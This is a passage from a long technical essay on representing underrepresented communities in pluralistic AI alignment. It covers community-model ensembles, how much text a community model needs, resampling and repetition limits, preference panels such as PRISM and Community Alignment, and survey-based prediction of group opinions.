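| Japan | 20.0% | 14.5% |
| India | 19.3% | 22.9% |
| Argentina | 16.5% | 12.9% |
| Nigeria | 9.4% | 6.4% |

The first column seems to decline neatly from the United States through Europe to the rest of the world. India comes first in the second column, mainly because the prompt had made the answers for India worse in three of the four models. Nigeria is last in both columns. (The Nigerian figure of 9.4 differs from the published 9.3 because of rounding.)

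Some of the improvement may also come from averaging itself, which reduces overconfidence. This explanation fits the large gains for aligned ChatGPT, whose answers became much more spread out in a separate test on American surveys. It fits unaligned ChatGPT less well, because the spread of its answers hardly changed in that test.

The results for groups within the United States are similarly mixed. The gain of 12.8 percent for political party, against 8.9 percent on average, suggests that the partisan corpora helped. But Feng and colleagues' results imply a gain of only about 6 percent for ideology, which the same corpora should have helped just as much. With ChatGPT, party also had the most room to improve, because even after the gain it had the lowest accuracy of the eight kinds of background.

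These results make it likely that the choice of communities affects who benefits, but they can't show by how much. The main models also date from 2023. Current models know far more about Nigeria and might need less help from a Nigerian community model, or might make better use of one. "ChatGPT" here means GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Feng and colleagues weren't certain that the model they used as its unaligned version really was one.

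In the rerun in *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare*, the ensemble's answers with LLaMA2-13B covered 22.2 percent of the relevant values, compared with the 29.4 percent reported in the original paper. This gap is another reason for caution. The rerun used the same older main model and didn't break the results down by country, so the figures for Nigeria have not yet been properly replicated.

### What a builder can do without new data

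A builder can at least find out who is missing, and should do so before looking for text. Elliott and Valliant distinguish a survey's target population from the people its method could reach and the smaller number it actually reaches. For an ensemble that answers questions about the Portuguese ban, the target might be everyone living in Portugal. The method could reach those who write in public on platforms that allow collection, and it actually reaches those whose communities have a model. A builder who starts from the available corpora sees only this last group.

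No list of communities will be complete, and people belong to several at once, but the builder can start with the communities a question affects most, such as the women who would have to pay the fines. If the builder published the list, with each community's approximate size and the reason it has no model, outsiders could object to the choices and point out omissions.

A general warning that some groups may be missing isn't enough. Bradley and colleagues make this point about surveys, where they consider a simple acknowledgment of possible bias insufficient. The coverage formula allows a builder to be more specific. Support in the missing community must lie somewhere between 0 and 100 percent, so the true total must lie between

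(1 − p)dᵣ and (1 − p)dᵣ + p

For the country with a missing quarter, the range is 45 to 70 percent. Its width always equals the missing share, p. The calculation needs only an estimate of p, perhaps from a census, but it assumes that the ensemble is right about everybody else.

An ensemble could show users this range instead of a single figure of 60 percent. Showing the range matters most when it includes 50 percent, because the missing community could then change which side has the majority. If only 2 percent of the country were missing, the range would run from 58.8 to 60.8 percent, and a note in the documentation would probably be enough.

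For summaries, the builder could run the program that Feng and colleagues used to trace sentences back to comments, and mark the sentences that came from the main model alone. For steering, the builder could make an even smaller change and add the option "none of these" to the prompt, so that a user who asks for the view of a community without a model learns that the model is missing.

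## How much text a community model needs and how far a small corpus stretches

Each Reddit corpus behind the default ensemble has at least 800,000 posts. Many communities without a model have some public text, but far less, perhaps a forum with 1,000 posts. Before paying to collect more, a builder needs to know how much text a community model requires and whether it's possible to get a better model from the same 1,000 posts.

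### What training on a community's text adds

A community would not need a corpus if a capable model could infer its values from its name and a short description. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do this on 75,000 comments from 15 Reddit forums about subjects such as games, science and politics. For each forum, the models had to distinguish 2,500 comments with scores (upvotes minus downvotes) in the forum's top 5 percent from 2,500 with scores below its 70th percentile.

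The results are in AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen popular comment above a randomly chosen less popular one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, prompted with the comment | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o, prompted with the comment, its parent comment and a description of the forum | 0.62 |
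| Small language models, fine-tuned, comment only | 0.64–0.65 |
| Small language models, fine-tuned, with parent comment and description | 0.70–0.71 |
| Encoder trained on all 15 forums | 0.73 |
| Encoder trained on one forum | 0.74 |

The encoder is ModernBERT, a model that classifies text instead of writing it. It has an advantage because it gives each comment a graded score, which usually produces a higher AUROC than the language models' answers of "high" or "low". Comparing the language models with each other is fairer, and in that comparison fine-tuned models with only 4 billion parameters beat GPT-4o, which is far larger. Without special instructions, prompted models rejected more than 80 percent of the comments that the forums valued, often because the comments were short, contained swearing or relied on inside jokes. GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini are old, and newer models may do better.

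Goyal and colleagues trained an encoder for each forum on about 4,000 comments, after setting aside a fifth of the forum's comments for testing. An encoder trained on about 60,000 comments from all 15 forums did no better on average, probably because forums reward different things. Friendly and supportive language made a comment more likely to be popular in advice forums, but slightly less likely in gaming, science and politics forums.

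This is compatible with the earlier health experiment, in which models with assigned roles mentioned nearly as many relevant values as fine-tuned ones. A general model can list what people might care about and still be bad at predicting what a particular group will approve of.

### Why accuracy falls in small forums

*VASTU* can't show how little text would have been enough, because every forum had the same number of comments. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) covers many more communities, with 12,149 questions from 6,919 subreddits. In one task, a model receives a profile of a subreddit, a post and about four real replies, and has to pick the reply the subreddit liked best. The best of 17 models was right 40 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent for guessing.

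Accuracy was clearly lower in subreddits with few subscribers, and Lin and Wei conclude that it correlates strongly with the amount of data available from a community. They may still be right, but subscriber count is a poor measure of text. A forum with two million subscribers who mostly read can produce less text than one with 5,000 hobbyists who write to each other every day. Lin and Wei also didn't train a separate model on each subreddit's posts for this test, so the supply of text could affect the results only through the profile and the models' general training.

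Small forums may also have less reliable test answers, because votes determine which answer counts as correct. If one reply has six upvotes and another has five, two more voters could have reversed the order. Even a perfect model of the forum's preferences would get some of these questions wrong. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to count the words each forum has produced and compare forums with similar numbers of votes.

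*CommunityBench* provides better evidence that a community's text matters. Models did better with a summary of a subreddit's discussions than with only its basic description, and better still with the raw conversations, which evidently contained something useful that the summaries left out.

### Corpus sizes that have worked

Researchers could find the minimum amount of text directly by training models on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 posts from a well-documented community, such as Democrats on Twitter, and comparing each model with surveys of that community. None of the projects discussed here did this, but they used very different amounts of text.

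Jiang and colleagues used 4.76 million tweets per party. *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment* (Chu, He and colleagues, 2024) used at most 10,000 per community. The researchers studied six Twitter communities concerned with dieting, body image and eating disorders, and fine-tuned a copy of Meta's Llama-3 on each community's tweets. They mixed in 52,000 general examples so that the models would still follow instructions.

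They then had each model write tweets and measured how far these were in meaning from the community's real tweets, so a lower number is better. The last column is for a model that was not fine-tuned but had 250 of the community's tweets in its prompt.

| Community | Tweets | Distance, fine-tuned | Distance, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critics of diet culture and eating disorders | 2,900 | 0.42 | 0.84 |
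| Body image | 3,300 | 0.74 | 1.25 |
| Keto and other diets | 10,000 | 0.50 | 1.19 |
| Supporters of eating disorders | 10,000 | 0.82 | 1.16 |
| Healthy lifestyle and weight loss | 10,000 | 0.82 | 1.11 |
| Weight loss drugs | 10,000 | 1.99 | 0.90 |

Fine-tuning helped in five of the six communities. The smallest corpus produced the closest match and one of the largest produced the worst, but this doesn't mean less text is better. Members of a small community may write more alike, and Chu and colleagues asked the models for tweets on 27 topics related to eating disorders, which may not suit people who talk about weight loss drugs. Still, a few thousand short posts were enough for a model to imitate how a community writes. An annotator who knew the subject preferred the fine-tuned model's tweet in 248 of 300 pairs.

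Chu and colleagues kept the 10,000 tweets that an existing Twitter model predicted best. This removes garbled text, but it probably also removes tweets from community members who write in unusual ways.

Newer base models are one likely reason so much less text was enough. Jiang and colleagues started from a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters that had not been trained on Twitter. Llama-3 is much larger and had presumably been trained on plenty of informal writing, so fine-tuning only had to adapt it to one community. A community whose language is rare in general training data would benefit less from this pretraining.

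By this standard, the invented community A from earlier might have enough text for a model. If each of the 144 members in its corpus had written 70 posts, the corpus would contain about 10,000 posts. A minimum number of people, like the 1,000 in that example, would still make sense.

### Cutting every corpus to the same size

Some builders deal with unequal corpora by discarding text from the larger ones. Jiang and colleagues had 7,554,409 usable Democratic tweets and 4,759,441 Republican ones. They randomly discarded about 2.8 million of the Democratic tweets so that differences between the two models would come from what each party wrote, not from how much. That is reasonable when comparing two groups with millions of tweets each.

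Cutting every community's text to the size of the smallest wastes a lot of data when one community is much smaller than the others. Suppose the researchers had added a third community with 50,000 tweets. Cutting each community to 50,000 would leave 150,000 of about 12.4 million tweets, or 1.2 percent. The Republicans would lose 99 percent of their text and the Democrats slightly more. The third community would gain nothing, because its model would train on the same 50,000 tweets either way.

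An ensemble doesn't need equal corpora, because its weights determine how much each community counts in the combined distribution. A builder may still want to limit the largest corpora to save computing, or because the main model might favour comments from better-trained community models. A fixed cap does this without cutting every corpus to the size of the smallest. A cap of 10,000 would give all three communities in this example equal corpora of a size that has worked elsewhere.

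### Changing the mixture in a shared model

Unequal corpora are a bigger problem when a single model learns from all the communities together, as multilingual models learn from many languages. If the model simply reads everything once, the largest community dominates. Developers often use temperature sampling to correct this. If community i has nᵢ posts, its share of the training text is

shareᵢ = nᵢᵃ / (n₁ᵃ + n₂ᵃ + … + nₖᵃ)

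The exponent a is between 0 and 1, and the "temperature" is 1/a. Each community's share is proportional to its number of posts when a = 1, and all communities have the same share when a = 0.

If three communities have 1,000,000, 100,000 and 1,000 posts, raising each count to the power a = 0.3 gives about 63.1, 31.6 and 7.9, which add up to 102.7. Their shares of the training text are therefore about 61, 31 and 8 percent. If the training run is as long as the whole collection (1,101,000 posts), the smallest community's share is about 85,000 posts. It has only 1,000, so each is used about 85 times. The largest community's share is about 677,000 posts, so nearly a third of its posts are never used.

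| a | Largest | Middle | Smallest | Times each of the smallest community's posts appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.8% | 9.1% | 0.1% | 1 |
| 0.7 | 82.8% | 16.5% | 0.7% | 7 |
| 0.3 | 61.5% | 30.8% | 7.7% | 85 |
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 367 |

None of this affects community models that are trained separately, because the only community text each one learns from is its own corpus. The builder can run more passes through that corpus without a sampling formula.

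A shared model can also neglect a small group later, when developers train it with rewards for good answers. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) proposes comparing each answer's reward with those typical of the same preference group, so that the majority's rewards don't set the standard for everyone. This doesn't require showing the model minority examples more often, but the developer still needs to know what the small group prefers.

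### How often a model can reuse the same text

Recent experiments suggest that 85 repeats is far too many. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained language models from scratch on limited text and calculated the value of a repeated token as

η = (E − U) / (D − U)

U is the number of different tokens in the corpus, and D is the total number the model is trained on, counting repeats. E is the number of fresh tokens that would produce an equally good model in one pass. Suppose a model trained twice on the same 100 million tokens is as good as one trained once on 190 million different tokens. The 100 million repeated tokens are then worth 90 million fresh ones, or 0.9 of a fresh token each.

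In the main experiments, a token read a second time was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens, so reading a corpus twice is almost as good as having twice as much text. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after four or five passes in training runs with fewer tokens per model parameter, and after about ten in the runs with the most. With a fixed corpus, the best number of passes fell as models grew, from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. Spreading the repeats across the training run worked better than replaying each portion of text several times in a row.

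A model can train on scarce text more times when that text is mixed with plenty of other text. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, carried out more than 2,000 training runs, many of which combined a small amount of German with unlimited English. The best results came from using the German text up to 15 or 20 times, compared with the usual advice of about four passes when all the text repeats. In a test with two small English collections, the best number of passes reached about 30. The fresh text seems to keep the model from simply memorizing the scarce text. Larger models overfitted sooner, learning the repeated text so closely that they got worse at predicting new text, but they still reached better results than smaller models before that happened.

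The formula Sedova and colleagues use for the value of scarce text shows why repeating it eventually stops helping:

value = S × (1 + ρ), where ρ = r₁ × (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/r₁))

S is the amount of scarce text, r is the number of times the model reads it, and r₁ is a constant they estimate from their experiments. However large r gets, ρ never exceeds r₁. Suppose, as an invented example, that r₁ is 10. Reading 1,000 posts 20 times is then worth about 9,500 fresh posts, and reading them 85 times is worth about 11,000, so the last 65 passes add only about 1,500. Even this is optimistic, because the formula doesn't allow extra passes to reduce the text's value. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, about a quarter of the repeated runs they could compare with a single pass over the same text did worse than the single pass.

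These studies trained new models on millions of tokens, while 1,000 posts of 50 tokens each amount to only 50,000. Fine-tuning an existing model is also a different task, so the exact limits may not carry over, but the risk of memorization probably does. Jiang and colleagues made ten passes through their training tweets, and their models often copied tweets word for word. They recommend fewer passes for anyone who wants less copying. In a small forum, a copied post could reveal who wrote it.

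*UniMax* (Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023) deals with the problem by capping how many times each language's text can repeat and dividing the rest of the training more evenly among the large languages. This method did better than temperature sampling on multilingual tests, and the advantage persisted in larger models. But a cap limits how much a small community can influence a shared model. In the three-community example, a cap of 20 would reduce the smallest community's share from 7.7 to 1.8 percent, and a cap of 4 would reduce it to 0.4 percent.

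Training settings can reduce the harm from repeating the same text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that strong weight decay, which keeps a model's parameters small, reduced overfitting by about 70 percent. This helps a builder get more out of 1,000 posts, but the model still learns only from what those posts contain.

### Borrowing from related communities and languages

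A builder can also get more text by defining the community more broadly. Sedova and colleagues tested a similar choice with web pages that a classifier had scored for quality. They compared training on the top 1 percent, repeated many times, with training on the top 10 percent, which included slightly worse pages but needed less repetition. By the end of training, the wider selection had a clearly lower loss (prediction error), at 2.33 compared with 2.80.

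The equivalent for a community would be to add text from similar communities. A builder with only a few posts by Portuguese women who wear the niqab could include posts by other Muslim women in Portugal. The model would probably write more fluently and give better-informed answers about Muslim life in the country. But the two groups might disagree about the face-covering ban, and the model would then represent the women the builder wanted to include less accurately, even though it predicted text better.

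*VASTU* suggests that borrowing text from another community is safer when both discuss the same subject. Forums on the same subject rewarded similar features of comments, with an average rank correlation of 0.71 (1 would mean the same order of importance), while forums on different subjects sometimes rewarded opposite features. Before combining two corpora, a builder could test whether a model trained on the other community's text predicts the small community's reactions.

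Training a model for one language partly on text from others is common because so many languages have little text. *ATLAS* (2025) proposes a formula for multilingual training that accounts for repeated text and the help a language gets from text in other languages. It notes that even for Hindi, Hebrew and Swahili, researchers struggle to gather enough results from training runs that don't repeat any text.

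How much a model can carry over varies by language. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) trained simple classifiers on language models' internal activity to recognize positive and negative text in African languages. Accuracy reached 84 percent for Mozambican Portuguese but only 58 to 60 percent for Amharic. They attribute the lower accuracy to Amharic's different writing system.

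A model learns mostly grammar, vocabulary and general knowledge from a related language. This can reduce the amount of text a community needs, since the model no longer has to learn how to write from the community's own posts, though it still has to learn the community's opinions from them. Plenty of Portuguese text helps a model write in Portuguese, but the model learns little from it about how niqab wearers view the ban.

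### Turning posts into training examples

Another option is to have a stronger model rewrite a community's posts as training material. *COMMUNITY-CROSS-INSTRUCT* (He, Chu and colleagues, 2024) did this for five political and three diet-related subreddits. GPT-4o received 50 comments from each subreddit on the same topic and wrote three open questions, with an answer for each subreddit, and two multiple-choice questions for testing. It was instructed to use only the comments, not prior knowledge of the subreddits.

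The training sets differed much less in size than the archives they came from. The subreddit r/Conservative had about 2.4 million comments and posts, and r/Liberal had about 36,000, but they yielded 303 and 234 training examples. Judging by the number of requests, GPT-4o received only about 5,000 texts from r/Conservative and 3,900 from r/Liberal. Generating the data cost about $2 for politics and $5 for diet.

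The results were mixed. The table shows how often a Llama-3.1 model with 8 billion parameters chose the expected answer out of four.

| Method | Politics | Diet |
|---|---|---|
| 300 comments in the prompt | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| Subreddit's name in the prompt | 61.6% | 65.8% |
| Fine-tuned on the generated examples | 60.2% | 69.2% |
| Fine-tuned, with the name in the prompt | 63.0% | 67.8% |

A few hundred examples did about as well as naming a subreddit that the model already knew. They might help more with an obscure forum, whose name would give the model little information. The test is weak, however, because GPT-4o also supplied the expected answers, and human annotators agreed with it on only 50 to 75 percent of the questions they checked, depending on the subreddit.

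Putting comments in the prompt worked poorly partly because the older model often gave irrelevant answers when the prompt was long. Current models handle long prompts much better, and 1,000 short posts would fit easily. With a very small corpus, a builder should probably try putting the posts in the prompt before training anything, especially since raw conversations helped in *CommunityBench*.

Generated examples can put a community's views into a more useful form, but they can't supply views that its members never expressed. If none of r/Liberal's comments mentioned face coverings, an answer on the subject would have to come from GPT-4o's general knowledge or from guesswork. He and colleagues also kept a topic only if at least two subreddits in the same field had discussed it, so a topic that only one of them discussed produced no training examples, however much its members had written about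 it.

### Learning from a few hundred judgments

Choosing between two answers takes less effort than writing a post, so some people who write little might still do it. Galatolo and Beloucif's method needs members of a group to mark the answer they prefer in only about 100 to 500 pairs. It runs each answer through a language model and trains a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to recognize the preferred answers from the model's internal activity. The probe then labels up to 50,000 more pairs, which developers use to train the final model.

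On one standard dataset of human preferences, the probe chose the preferred answer 57 to 62 percent of the time, close to the rate of about 63 percent at which human annotators agreed with each other. Five language models that Galatolo and Beloucif asked to label the pairs directly did no better than chance. Training on the probe's labels worked better than training on the 500 human labels alone, and in most of their settings it was competitive with training on 50 to 100 times as many human labels.

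Those tests used standard datasets, so they don't show that the method works for a small community. Galatolo and Beloucif studied preferences from a culturally diverse group of people, but only to see how models represent those preferences internally. The models' internal activity differed between preferred and rejected answers before alignment training, but the difference was much weaker or gone afterwards. Ordinary AI assistants may therefore be poor judges of what less typical groups want, and a builder should try the probe on a model without this training.

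In *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, Gerard and Volkova (2026) treat replies that a forum keeps and engages with as accepted, instead of asking people for judgments. To score a new reply, their method finds the most similar past discussions and measures how closely the reply resembles the replies accepted there. They used it for communities such as eating disorder support groups, where asking people to rate answers could do harm. Human annotators and experts preferred the resulting models' replies to those from ordinary fine-tuning or prompting.

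This method needs a reasonably large archive, because with only 1,000 posts the most similar past discussion may not be very similar. Gerard and Volkova also warn that accepted replies reflect the values of the members who are most able or willing to take part. Quieter members could disagree with those replies, and the data would not show it.

### Why resampling can't help an absent community

Resampling can give a small corpus more weight in a shared model, and a few repeats are almost as good as fresh text, but resampling can't help a community with no text. With n = 0, temperature sampling gives the community a share of zero for any a above 0. At a = 0 the builder could reserve an equal share for it, but would have no text to fill it. The formula for repeated text also gives a value of zero when S = 0, however many passes the model makes.

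Most of the other methods also need some text from the community. GPT-4o needs existing comments to turn into examples, and accepted replies have to come from an existing forum. A builder can still borrow text from neighbouring communities, but if the community contributes none of its own, the model will represent those neighbours instead.

The same problem affects people who are missing from their community's corpus. Repeating the posts of community A's 144 contributors adds nothing from its other 99,856 members. A method based on judgments could include some of them, because people who have never posted can still say which of two answers they prefer, but someone has to find them and ask.

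## Asking people directly through surveys and preference panels

Developers can survey people who never post online. Pollsters choose which population to study before they collect any data, so a group can be represented without an archive of text if its members are willing to respond.

If a survey already covers the user's question, the builder can put the group's result into the ensemble's weighted average without a community model. If it covers only other questions, a model trained on the results may be able to predict the missing answer. Respondents can also compare answers written by a chatbot, and developers can use the resulting preference data to train a model to write what the group prefers.

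### What 15,000 people wanted from a chatbot

For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) collected preference data in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They began with online sessions for about 200 people in each country. Participants judged prepared answers, wrote their own and voted on each other's. Two contrasts stood out, both known from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One is between traditional or religious values and secular-rational ones. The other is between "survival" values, which emphasize economic and physical security, and "self-expression" values, which emphasize individual autonomy.

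The polling company YouGov then recruited 3,000 adults per country, matched to the national population on age, gender, education and region. Each saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as asking for help with stage fright, and chose among four answers. Two answers leaned toward opposite ends of a value contrast, one was balanced, and one was the default answer of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. On one contrast, a secular-rational choice scored 1, a balanced one 0.5 and a traditional one 0. Scoring on the other contrast worked the same way. The main analysis excluded choices of the default answer.

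People's average scores varied widely within every country, but the countries differed little on these requests. A single model of Italian values would therefore miss most of the disagreement among Italians.

Zhang and colleagues tested 21 language models, whose answers varied far less than people's did. When the models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41 percent of people scored at least as high as the lowest model scores on both scales. The tilt was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved toward traditional and survival values.

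### Why people need different answers to choose from

Developers usually collect preferences by sampling a few answers independently from one or more models and asking people to pick the best. This works badly when the answers are nearly the same. Given the message "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", GPT-4o produced four replies that all began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. Someone who would rather hear "get back to work" can't express that preference by choosing among them.

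On average across models, only 15 percent of these sets of four answers included a traditional answer, and 30 percent included a survival one. Raising the temperature didn't reliably help, because more random wording doesn't necessarily express different values.

Zhang and colleagues' solution is negatively correlated sampling, in which each answer makes similar answers less likely to join the set. They tell the model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The model writes all four together, so each can differ from the ones before it. Coverage of traditional values rose to 60 percent and of survival values to 53 percent. One of GPT-4o's new replies about procrastination suggested starting with five minutes of work, and another defended slowing down.

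They then tested whether a model could learn more from these sets, using requests from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), an earlier collection of preferences. A GPT-4o judge chose the answer in each set that best matched one value, as a person with that preference might. The researchers trained models on these choices and measured how often the judge preferred a trained model's answers to the original model's. A score of 50 percent means training made no difference. The table shows results for Llama-3.3-70B trained with direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of chosen and rejected answers.

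| Value the judge preferred | One model, independent answers | 21 models, independent answers | One model, negatively correlated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |

Using 21 models barely helped, because they tended to give the same kind of answer. Negatively correlated sampling scored highest in 31 of 32 comparisons across all values, training methods and model sizes.

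The same judge chose the answers and scored the results, so the experiment shows that a model can learn a preference once the answers differ, but not that people with traditional values would like the trained model. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only two value contrasts. A language model still writes all the options, so four "diverse" answers about the face-covering ban could all be outsiders' guesses, and a woman who wears the niqab would have to pick the least wrong one. The early sessions handled this better because participants could write their own answer.

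### Who was on the panels

The resulting dataset, Community Alignment, has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators. They were hired separately through a data-labeling platform and are much less representative than the 15,000 YouGov respondents.

People over 55 struggled with the software and often needed help by video call. They made up 4 percent of annotators in India and 12 percent in the United States, with the other countries in between. In India, 69 percent of annotators were men. People with no more than secondary education made up 7 to 17 percent of annotators, depending on the country. All annotators needed some English, because the instructions were in English and the company checking quality had to be able to read their explanations.

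Zhang and colleagues ran a second round of recruitment to reach underrepresented groups and selected a subset of 2,215 people balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. They could not balance it on education, and they warn against treating it as fully representative. People in all other countries are missing. The published breakdowns don't cover religion, and for France they report immigrant status instead of ethnicity, so a builder couldn't use them to find out how many French Muslim women took part.

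PRISM, from late 2023, covered more countries with fewer people.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Countries of residence | 38 | 5 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Typical comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |

Kirk and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. They aimed for samples of 300 in the United Kingdom and the United States that matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity, and ran separate studies in 33 other countries. Participants described their values, religion and ethnicity in their own words, then talked to several models at once about subjects they chose and rated the replies.

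The participants had to speak English and use a laptop or desktop computer. About 63 percent were from the United States, the United Kingdom or the rest of Europe, compared with 8 percent from Africa and 4 percent from Asia. Only 19 of the 1,500 had no education beyond primary school. The sample included 31 Muslims and 5 Hindus, too few to represent either religion even in one country.

Kirk and colleagues also tested how much it matters who is asked. They repeatedly drew samples of Americans, let each sample pick its favorite model, and checked how everybody else had rated that model. The population as a whole tended to rate the models picked by samples of 100 White people higher than those picked by representative samples, but people who weren't White were worse off with the White samples' picks. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would have preferred the all-White panel.

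### Predicting a group's answers from other surveys

No survey covers every question, so several teams have trained models to predict the missing answers. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, built a dataset called SubPOP. Its training set has 3,229 questions from the American Trends Panel, the Pew survey used to build OpinionQA, with the answers of 22 groups defined by traits such as region, income and religion.

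For each question and group, the model outputs a probability for every answer option. Training reduces

loss = Σ p(a) × log(p(a)/m(a))

where p(a) is the share of the group that chose answer a, m(a) is the model's probability for it, and the sum runs over all the options. The loss is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it becomes large if the model gives a low probability to an answer that many members chose. This suits a group that disagrees internally, because the model has to learn the minority's share as well as the most popular answer.

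Each group supplies one distribution of answers per question. In one of Pew's surveys, Muslims were 0.7 percent of respondents and White people were 66 percent, but both groups supply the same number of training examples.

Suh and colleagues tested the models on Pew questions left out of training and on the General Social Survey, which a different organization runs. They measured error with the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability has to move, and how far along the answer scale, to turn the distribution of predicted answers into the real one. So predicting "very likely" when most people said "somewhat likely" is a smaller error than predicting "very unlikely".

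| Method | New Pew questions | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Same probability for every option | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| *Modular Pluralism* ensemble | 0.285 | 0.279 |
| Mistral-7B, told the group | 0.153 | 0.187 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on surveys | 0.096 | 0.115 |
| Llama-3-70B, told the group | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama-3-70B, fine-tuned on surveys | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Real respondents, resampled | 0.031 | 0.033 |

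The ensemble of community models did worse than giving every option the same probability. This was not quite a fair test, because Suh and colleagues used the ensemble's steerable mode instead of its mode for distributions. The main model, a version of GPT-3.5, also tended to put most of its probability on one option. The ensemble was much better at naming a group's most popular answer, where it cut the error rate from 72.7 to 55.6 percent.

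Fine-tuning on surveys also helped with groups outside the 22 used in training. For Llama-2-7B, it closed 47 percent of the gap between prompting and resampled respondents for the training groups, and 43 percent for the others. It closed less of the gap for Orthodox Christians (30 percent) and for people whose race was recorded as "other" (28 percent).

The labels for these groups were new to the model, but their members' answers were already included in the results for other groups. People over 65, for example, weren't one of the 22 groups, but their answers still counted toward the results for women, Southerners or Protestants. The test therefore doesn't show what happens to a community that the survey never reached.

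*Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) trained models on the World Values Survey, which can reach people who are offline because most interviews are face to face. The training improved predictions even for countries it left out and for a separate Pew survey. But the best models were still far from perfect, especially on new questions, and their predictions varied less between countries than the real answers did. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) also reports that fine-tuning on surveys can erase differences between cultures.

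### How many respondents a group needs

When a survey asks n randomly chosen members of a group a yes-or-no question, its estimate of the share p who would say yes has a typical error of √(p(1 − p)/n). If the group is evenly divided, that error is 5 percentage points with 100 respondents and 2.5 with 400. The usual 95 percent margin of error is about twice as large.

Even a large national survey may include too few members of a small group to measure its views accurately. In a sample of 2,500 people, a group that makes up 0.7 percent of the population supplies about 18 respondents, so the typical error in an estimated percentage is 12 points. In SubPOP, resampling the Muslim respondents changed their results by an average distance of 0.089. That is slightly more than the distance between the fine-tuned Llama-3-70B's predictions and White Americans' answers (0.084). The model's distance for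 Muslims was 0.144, but part of that is noise in the survey data.

Dividing a group into smaller subgroups quickly leaves few respondents in each. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), which tests simulated respondents, points out that a reliable distribution of answers requires enough people from each group to answer each question. A survey with 400 Muslim respondents might include only a handful of women under 30 who wear the niqab.

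A model can reduce the number of people a survey needs to ask, though not by much so far. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) measures a prediction's accuracy by how many real group members a pollster would have to ask to do equally well. On 113 poll questions, using the overall result to predict the answers of Democrats, Republicans and independents was as accurate as asking 11 members of the group. Two open models that also saw the overall result matched the accuracy of asking 14 and 20 members, while three smaller ones did worse than the overall result alone.

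The formula for sampling error shows why this shortcut fails for unusual groups. A guess that is off by g is about as good as asking

n = p(1 − p)/g²

people. For an evenly divided group and a gap of 15 points, that gives 0.25/0.0225, or 11 people. In the earlier example of the face-covering ban, support was 5 percent in the missing group and 54 percent among everyone else. Using the 54 percent as a guess for the group would be worth 0.0475/0.24, or about a fifth of one respondent. Asking a single member at random would be more informative.

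Builders also have to decide how to use a small set of answers. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) points out that if they use all of it for fine-tuning, they have nothing left for correcting the model afterwards. A simple correction is

estimate = average prediction for the whole group + average of (real answer − prediction) for the respondents

Suppose a model predicts 40 percent support across a list of 5,000 members. For the 100 members who were surveyed, it predicted 38 percent support, but 50 percent said yes. Adding the 12-point difference to the model's overall prediction gives a corrected estimate of 52 percent. This fixes the model's average error even if the model is poor, provided the 100 are typical of the group. But the correction has sampling error because it relies on only 100 responses, so the estimate is less precise than one from a survey of thousands.

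### What the answers leave out

Researchers can recruit the right people for a panel and still ask them the wrong questions. Community Alignment includes 1,146 requests that Zhang and colleagues prepared in advance with a language model. They told the model to avoid several sensitive areas, including politics, hate speech and civil rights, so the prepared requests were unlikely to cover topics such as a ban on face coverings. Annotators could raise these topics in their own requests, but other annotators may not have answered the same questions.

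PRISM shows that people choose different subjects when they can. For instance, participants from every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did. A fixed list written by Americans would probably have given the subject more attention than people elsewhere wanted. But free choice makes answers harder to compare, and with only 31 Muslim participants, a subject that mattered to some of them might never have come up.

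Translation adds another difficulty. Zhang and colleagues wrote their survey in English and had professionals translate it, dropping a few requests that made little sense outside the United States, such as how to get a good score on the SAT, a college admissions test. GPT-4o recognized the intended values about equally well in all five languages, so the main contrasts probably survived translation. But a Hindi speaker and an American may still disagree about how religious or polite the same answer is.

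Survey answers also don't teach a model how a group argues. SubPOP's models can predict that 30 percent of a group will choose option B, but they don't learn the reasons. That prediction is enough to estimate a distribution of answers. To write a summary or a steered answer, the main model needs a comment to work from, and without one it would have to invent the group's argument.

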